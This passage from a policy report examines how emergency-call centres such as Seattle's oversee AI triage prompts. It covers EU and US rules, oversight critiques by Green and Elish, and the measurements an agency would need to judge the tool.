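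The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for emergency-call systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The original Act gives public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already use comply, so a centre that bought an AI tool early could use it for years without meeting these requirements.

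### US rules and professional standards

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and must stop using any system that doesn't meet these requirements unless they obtain a waiver.

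The memorandum doesn't bind city or county 911 centres. Even if it did, its definition would leave unclear whether the rules covered a tool like Seattle's. The software is hardly a principal basis for dispatchers' decisions if they ignore most of its prompts, but it is if they accept nearly all of them. An agency would therefore have to measure how often dispatchers follow the prompts to know whether the rules applied.

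Standards from emergency-number bodies mostly concern how people handle calls. NENA's standard sets a target of answering 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds, which creates the same pressure as the Oslo target. A 2015 joint standard from APCO and NENA recommends that centres review at least 2% of their calls for quality. Centres could include AI prompts in those reviews without a new process.

The Welsh ambulance study described earlier went further by planning a safety case before any use of the software. Sujan and colleagues noted that Corti had trained its system on American and Australian English, Danish and Swedish, and that there might be too few cardiac arrest calls in Welsh to train it well. Under their plan, the developer would have to provide evidence that the system could handle such calls. Seattle's technology officer had raised a similar concern about accents in 2019, but nothing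 required the department to answer it before the prompts went live.

### When oversight protects the system instead of the public

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require, so the requirement doesn't prevent harm. It can even make matters worse, because an official can defend a flawed system by pointing to the person who approves its output. Green proposed that an agency show, before adopting an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public could then review the agency's case.

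In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the operator in the loop to the part of a car that is built to crush in a collision. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and the organisation behind it, because the operator can be blamed for events they had little control over.

Seattle's arrangement carries that risk. If every decision belongs to the dispatcher, as Corti and the department both emphasise, the dispatcher could also be blamed for a wrong transfer that the software suggested. A promise not to penalise dispatchers for ignoring prompts does not cover this case, and they also need to know what happens if they follow a prompt that turns out to be wrong.

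A fairer rule would judge dispatchers on what they knew and had time to check. Supervisors would review accepted and rejected prompts in the same way, since staff who must justify only their overrides learn to agree with the software. The people who chose the software, set its threshold and decided how many dispatchers to employ would be responsible for errors that a careful dispatcher couldn't have caught.

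Green's argument is strongest against approval that is only a formality. People catch errors when they have the authority to act, enough time and independent information. The researchers who checked the Dekle Beach damage map had all three, and they withheld labels that were mostly wrong. Baltimore County's reviewers saw the footage and correctly cancelled the alert, although they couldn't call off everyone who had received it. The experiments that Vaccaro's team combined also support this for tasks that people do better than the AI.

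Giving staff the authority to override an AI isn't enough. Sweden's dispatchers were free to override the ranking, and doing so lowered their accuracy. This supports Green's demand for evidence more than it supports removing the human. An agency that relies on human oversight should have to show that its own staff prevent more harm than they cause on a normal shift.

### What an agency would have to measure

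The table applies that test to a tool like Seattle's.

| Measure | What it would show | What Seattle has reported |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts displayed, followed and rejected | Whether dispatchers respond to the advice | No figure |
| Outcomes of a random sample of callers transferred after a prompt | How often dispatchers follow wrong advice | The department stops tracking the calls |
| Outcomes of callers kept despite a prompt | How often dispatchers reject right advice | No figure |
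| Results with prompts shown and hidden at random | What the prompts change | Only a 32% rise in transfers |
| Results by language, accent, disability and race | Whether some callers face more errors | No figure, despite the 2019 memo |
| Time available for each decision, and number of calls waiting | Whether dispatchers can realistically check | No figure |
| Time from a nurse's decision to the ambulance's arrival | Whether a correction comes soon enough | Left to the contractor |

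The agency should decide in advance what result would make it change or withdraw the tool. Otherwise it can present almost any number as a success, as happened with the rise in transfers. Someone other than the vendor should do the analysis, or at least be able to repeat it.

Small reviews won't be enough. A department that transfers 10,000 calls a year and reviews 2% of them will examine 200. Even if all 200 transfers were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 1.5%, or 150 callers a year. If one in 20 callers speaks limited English, the sample would include only about ten of them, and ten correct transfers would be consistent with an error rate of up to 26% for that group. To answer the question the technology officer raised in 2019, the department would have to review a much larger share of these callers' transfers than of other transfers.
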